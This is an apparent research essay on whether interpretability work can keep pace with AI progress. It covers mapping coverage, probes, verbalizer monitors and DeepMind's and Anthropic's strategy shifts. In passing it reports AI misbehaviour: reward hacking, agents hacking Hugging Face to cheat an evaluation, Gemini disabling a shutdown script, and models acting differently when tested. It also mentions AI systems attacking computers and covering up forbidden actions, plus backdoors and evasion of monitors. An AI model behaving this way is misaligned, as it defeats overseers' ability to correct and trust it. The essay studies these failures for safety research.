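The table applies the coverage formula to neuron descriptions, dictionaries and hand-traced circuits. The first four rows are based on a guess that a new base network appears once a year, and the last uses the 33-day release interval.

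| Scenario | Throughput growth a year | Work growth a year | Carry-over | Coverage now | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron descriptions on $5 million a year (guess) | 1.5-fold, from cheaper chips | 1.5- to 1.9-fold | 0 (guess) | 100% | 100% |
| Billion-feature dictionaries on a fixed share of laboratory compute | 4-fold, as at OpenAI | 3.6- to 5.6-fold | 0 (guess) | 6% | 2–8% |
| The same, with features reused | 4-fold | 3.6- to 5.6-fold | 40% (guess) | 10% | 4–14% |
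| The same dictionaries on a flat budget, nothing reused | 1.5-fold | 3.6- to 5.6-fold | 0 (guess) | 6% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Circuits for 10,000 test prompts (guess), traced by 27 people | none (guess) | 1.2- to 1.7-fold (guess) | 0 (guess) | 6% | 1–4% |

The 1.5-fold gain comes from Epoch AI's estimate that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. The 40% carry-over is optimistic because it is the middle of the savings Chen and colleagues measured on two small, closely related models. The work estimate in the circuit row assumes that hours per prompt grow in proportion to the number of neurons a model uses on each token.

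Only neuron descriptions would stay complete. Describing and checking all 60 million neurons of the example model would cost about $412,000, a twelfth of the assumed budget of $5 million a year. That budget would just about cover redoing the work from scratch every 33 days. After three years, even at the faster growth rate, it would still cover the work almost six times over. However, this map leaves out attention and doesn't show which combinations of neurons represent rare concepts.

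In the two dictionary rows with a fixed share of compute, coverage could rise or fall, depending mostly on whether a laboratory's total compute grows faster than its largest training runs. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes slower growth in training runs plausible. If the largest runs grow threefold a year instead of fivefold, dictionary work grows only 2.4- to 3.3-fold, and coverage rises as long as total compute keeps quadrupling.

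The leading laboratories' compute probably can't quadruple every year for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry's. Growth in training runs would probably slow too, so this limit matters less for coverage than for the laboratories.

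On a flat budget, coverage by wide dictionaries falls sharply at every growth rate in the table. Cheaper chips alone can't make up the difference, because the target grows more than twice as fast as chips improve.

### The scarcer of compute and labour

A single number for throughput hides the fact that mapping takes both compute and labour. Let *K* be the chip-hours available in a year and *k* the chip-hours each unit of mapping takes. Let *L* and *l* be the same for people's hours. Then

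M = the smaller of K/k and L/l

Adding more of one input doesn't raise coverage when another input is the limit. Training wide dictionaries is limited by compute, since few people need to watch a training run. For neuron descriptions, the limit is the human time needed to check them. If a person spent ten minutes on each of 60 million descriptions, the work would take 5,000 person-years. Checking one in a thousand would take five person-years, which a laboratory could manage, but the sample would only estimate the error rate and leave most of the errors in place.

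Partial automation has the same limit. Explaining one prompt by hand takes about eight hours, counting failed attempts. If one of those hours (a guess) goes to judgements that only a person can make, automating the other seven speeds up the work at most eightfold, however many agents the team runs. In connectomics, the equivalent limit is imaging speed. Wellcome's 20 microscopes would need five years to image a mouse brain even if proofreading took no time.

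If language models also take over the judgements, compute replaces human labour and only the first limit remains. Cammarata recommends something close to this, studying the network directly and running "experiments at agentic scale" to test explanations of its neurons. The neuron row of the table depends on people accepting descriptions that only machines have checked.

### Maps that arrive late

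The formula gives coverage on the last day before the next release. If coverage rises steadily from its starting level, its average over the interval is (1 + u)/2 of that final figure. The average is therefore 95% of the final figure with 90% carry-over, but only half of it with none. A team that finishes mapping each model just as its successor is released has a complete map of every model except the one people are starting to use.

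A late map still has some value. Customers often keep using an older model for months, and whatever carries over to the next model comes from the old map. A developer can also start mapping before release, as soon as pretraining ends. Outside researchers can't start that early, and they can't map the neurons of closed models even after release. A map of the mouse brain that arrives five years late describes the brain just as well.

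### Better models as better mappers

The scenarios treat throughput and target size as independent, but AI models already do much of the labelling and grouping, and a more capable model may do it better. If each new model speeds up mapping by a larger factor than it increases the work, coverage rises on the same budget.

The same models also speed up the development of their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation. In the week when safety work took 6% of Anthropic's research compute, AI-led research and development took about 12%, according to EconoTimes. Some of the AI-led work may itself be safety research, but if most of it goes into capabilities, better models increase the target's growth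 at least as much as they increase throughput.

Policy could let interpretability benefit from a new model before capabilities research does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves its own successors. Under the version quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. The restriction covers only work on capabilities, so interpretability researchers could presumably use the new model to speed up mapping at once, two or three months before it could speed up the development of its successor.

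Lifland, who models AI timelines at the AI Futures Project, estimates that such a period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout.

A pause gives mappers time more directly, by lengthening *T*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. A team mapping the network gains the full six weeks. If new base networks arrive once a year, the delay raises coverage by about 12%, from 6% to nearly 7% in the dictionary scenario. Releases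 in the meantime would come from further training of the existing network, where carry-over is highest.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work can keep up. The pause may not lengthen *T*, because the newest model would still change as often as before if the company kept training and using new models internally. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, citing the same essay, notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which would raise *L*.

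### Amodei's 2025 forecast

The best-known forecast for the field is in Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), which describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035) it would be a sophisticated and dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI". He worried that this would be too late, because AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

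His figures put coverage at about 3%, which may be too high. He credited Anthropic with finding over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. But only about 12 million features in the largest Sonnet dictionary ever fired, which would put coverage at just over 1% of his guessed billion, and that dictionary described a single layer.

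His worry about AI progress has held up so far, judging by his own account of the summer of 2026. The interpretability goal looks hard to reach in time. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company then had less than a month left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, or a little over a year if it means by the end of 2027.

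The goal was to detect problems, which may not require a complete map, and a complete map is no longer the main aim of either of the two largest company teams. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear more directly on safety. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. One reason Lindsey gave is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers learn less from reading it. These changes could slow progress towards a full map even if the laboratories spend more on interpretability.

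## Does safety work need a complete map?

The two company teams can afford to give up on a complete map only if safety work can do without one. The argument that it can't has three steps:

1. A dangerous mechanism in a model may be rare. It might be active on only a tiny fraction of texts.
2. A partial map tends to leave out whatever is rare.
3. So if researchers search a partial map and find nothing dangerous, they have learned little about whether the model is safe.

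The conclusion can be put in numbers. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that the model contains a dangerous mechanism, and *s* the probability that the search would find it if it were there. After a search that finds nothing, the probability falls to

p′ = p(1 − s) / (1 − p·s)

| Chance that the search would find the mechanism | Probability of danger after a clean search, starting from 10% |
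|---|---|
| 6% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The 6% in the top row is the coverage that billion-feature dictionaries reached in the previous section's scenario. If *s*, the chance of finding a dangerous mechanism, equals coverage, a clean result is almost no evidence that the mechanism is absent. But *s* can be much higher than coverage if researchers search in the right place, and lower if the mechanism is rarer than a typical feature. However, a single confirmed dangerous mechanism is enough to act on, even if researchers have mapped little of the model.

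### Are dangerous mechanisms rare, and do partial maps miss them?

Rare mechanisms are certainly possible. A backdoor's hidden trigger, for example, might never occur in ordinary text.

The problems people have found in frontier models look more common. In reward hacking, for example, a model games the test that scores it instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour, and that probes that read the model's activations can detect it in real time. It also describes a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

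This evidence is biased toward common problems, though, because people notice those first. A mechanism active once in a billion tokens could exist in today's models without anyone having seen its effects.

In a footnote to the post that announced a change of direction for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith and co-authors suggest that networks roughly consist of some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. The researchers are willing to ignore the heuristics or limit the damage these can do. That is reasonable if the worst dangers, such as a model that deceives its developers over many steps, depend on the legible part. Those dangers probably do to some extent, because sustained deception would seem to require concepts the model uses often, such as who will read its answer. But a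 backdoor trigger could easily be in the long tail of heuristics.

The claim that partial maps miss rare things holds up well for dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary, for example, was missing some London boroughs. The DeepMind team also reports that larger dictionaries keep capturing concepts that smaller ones left in the unexplained error.

A researcher who already has a rare concept in mind can write a thousand examples of it in an afternoon and train a probe on them. Rarity therefore mainly makes it harder to find dangers that nobody has thought of.

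A complete map could miss things too, because some of its labels would be wrong. If 1% of the labels in a map of 60 million neurons were wrong, 600,000 neurons would be mislabelled. A labeller is also likely to overlook a neuron's rare second use.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested the resulting dictionaries on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including those wrapped in jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safeguards). Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected dictionaries to do especially well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector that relied on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

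The detectors were trained on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts. The hardest test used 3,850 held-out prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capital letters.

A plain linear probe did almost perfectly. Its score was 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where the score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Detectors built from the dictionary did worse:

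- A detector that used the best single feature couldn't even fit the training examples.
- A detector that used about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the dictionary on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the plain probe.

The team also trained a probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. It scored about 0.002 lower than the plain probe on familiar prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

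Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the dictionary failed this test. It may lack some of the right concepts. Or the model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would fail.

Their dictionaries did help reveal a flaw in the training data. A feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, which showed that only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed the data, which probably helped the plain probe too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match dictionaries at this kind of debugging. They wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising early results kept disappearing once they had tried hard to find a strong alternative method.

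The DeepMind team still considers dictionaries a good way to discover things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. When the target is already known, the team recommends collecting examples and training a probe.

In December 2025 the team announced its move to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers pick a problem that matters for safety, choose a test that stands in for it (a "proxy task"), and try the simplest methods first. The team gave several reasons for the change. It was disappointed by progress towards full reverse engineering, and existing methods struggled with large models that act over many steps. Models also often compensate when researchers switch off one of their parts, which makes experiments hard to interpret. And the scores the team had spent 2024 improving didn't show what a dictionary could be used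 for.

Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single contrasting pair of prompts and worked better than those from dictionaries. The direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but treats it as something to check for.

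In another case the team needed no access to the model's internals. While working through a list of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. In follow-up work, another group found that the same fix didn't always work on some of OpenAI's coding models.

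### Anthropic's turn to monitors and investigations

One reason for the change Anthropic announced on 3 December 2026 was that models' reasoning was becoming harder to read. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

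Lindsey also points to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Interpretability can help investigators learn why a model acted as it did in a particular case, even without a map of the rest of the model.

Anthropic's team has therefore put more work into tools that turn activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words. The other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original, so the text has to carry the information in the activation.

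They used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model's activations represented a conversation as a test although the model never wrote this down, and they corroborated the findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data.

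The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the verbalizer can make up the thoughts it is supposed to report. Simpler reading tools have a similar problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one that uses a single linear map per layer, partly by filtering out spurious words.

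According to Lindsey, a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is working well enough that Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on it, though not yet its main defence.

### What targeted tools cost

A probe or a verbalizer costs something to build for each model and something each time it runs:

cost per model = B + c · U

Here *B* is the cost of building the tool, *c* the cost of one reading and *U* the number of readings. Unlike the cost of training a dictionary, this doesn't depend on the number of features.

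The table compares the compute needed for one reading, using the example model with 100 layers, a width of 19,000 and 450 billion active parameters. Running that model on one token takes about 9×10¹¹ FLOP, or two per active parameter.

| Tool | FLOP per reading | Compared with running the model on one token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 4×10⁴ | 1/24,000,000 |
| Linear probe on all 100 layers | 4×10⁶ | 1/240,000 |
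| Billion-feature dictionary on one layer | 4×10¹³ | 42 times |
| Verbalizer writing 100 tokens about one activation | 9×10¹³ | 100 times |
| Billion-feature dictionaries on all 100 layers | 4×10¹⁵ | 4,200 times |

A probe takes very little compute because the model has already computed the activations, so a developer can run one on every token customers send. A verbalizer takes too much compute for that, but using it on one token in 10,000 would add only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

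The verbalizer's advantage over a dictionary is that it costs less to build. If training took ten million activations (a guess), with 100-token descriptions, it would need roughly 6×10²¹ FLOP, or about $12,000 of chip time at the prices assumed earlier, compared with $1.7 billion for billion-feature dictionaries. Even if training took a thousand times as many activations, the verbalizer would cost less than a hundredth as much as the dictionaries.

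In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also combined a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases, and the language model judges only the prompts whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. One such combination beat Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini.

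Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a similar saving for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 combined with a small separate classifier cut computation about 100-fold and could resist jailbreaks better than the small classifier alone.

The building work has to be repeated for each new model, and even an ordinary update can break an old probe in ways that are easy to overlook. A probe raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. If an update raises the scores of harmless and harmful prompts by the same amount, the probe still ranks them correctly, but many more harmless prompts set off the alarm. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found shifts of this kind after real model updates, and checking the ranking missed most of them. Estimating the false-alarm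 rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of the damaging updates. This check needs no harmful examples, so a developer can run it every month.

### What a targeted tool can miss, and how anyone would know

Probes often fail on text that differs from their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones. One reason is that averaging over a long document dilutes a short harmful passage, so the team designed probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens. The new probes helped, but they only partly solved the problems with multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, and they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

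A high test score can also be a poor guide to how an alarm will perform in use. If one conversation in a million is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms and one real one per million conversations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a case in which a near-perfect score did not mean that the probe had identified the malicious content, and another in which interventions triggered by a monitor with a good score made the system less successful.

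The best available check is to plant problems in a model and count how many the tools find. In the hidden-goal study, one group trained a secret goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to uncover it. Tests like this can estimate *s*, the chance of finding a problem that is there, but the number of trials limits how precise the estimate is. Even if auditors found all 30 planted problems, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

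Planted problems may also be easier to find than real ones. Smith and co-authors point out that the researchers in that study had a dataset containing the documents that taught the model its goal, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Researchers also can't plant a kind of problem they haven't imagined. To find such problems, developers depend on tools that search without a target, such as dictionaries, neuron descriptions and verbalizers, and they can't directly measure how much those tools miss.

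The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. It says that many of the techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

### The case for still aiming at full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, lead author of OpenAI's 2024 work on dictionaries, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal defence of the older goal of full understanding. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which shows at once that several assumptions were wrong. He expects full understanding to matter most when a model's behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether it is scheming.

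Gao also argues that a developer who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of when it will stop working on future systems. He thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are just hoping the methods last long enough.

Gao also argues that progress on the ambitious approach can be measured. The strictest tests of an explanation currently give every method a score of zero, so there is plenty of room to improve. As evidence of progress, he compares a circuit from 2022, which used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, with recent ones that explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The recent circuits come from small models that his team trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, so they don't show that the same is possible for an existing frontier model. Gao guesses that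 the techniques can be extended. Anthropic's circuit tracing does work on commercial models, but it gave useful insight on only about a quarter of prompts.

One reply to Gao is that the goal is unattainable. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require knowledge of the whole model, to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that changes the answer. If researchers settle for good but uncertain arguments, it isn't clear how their work differs from pragmatic interpretability. This is a strong objection to the idea that a complete map would guarantee safety, but it has less force against Gao's comparison with a debugger, since programmers benefit from debuggers without proving their programs correct.

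In another reply, a commenter supports Gao, arguing that if developers train or select models using a monitor's signal, they reward models whose activations hide the problem from it. Pragmatic tools may therefore stop helping beyond some point. A deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause, and might be harder for a model to evade. The commenter would judge ambitious research by what it could achieve with ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour. If Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job holds, that research would be more likely to succeed.

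DeepMind's post drew criticism from both directions. One critic argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that research aimed at visible results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from small improvements, which can substantially reduce the risk from AI. A long-time sceptic called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and thought the field should have seen the problem years earlier. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the change, warns that a proxy task drifts away from the real goal as researchers optimise for it. The DeepMind team makes the same point with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark but fail on real deception.

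Basic research sometimes has practical benefits. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts notes that the discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model.

DeepMind's team wants reverse engineering to continue as one approach among several. Shallow Review (2025), a survey of AI safety research, estimated that 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering.
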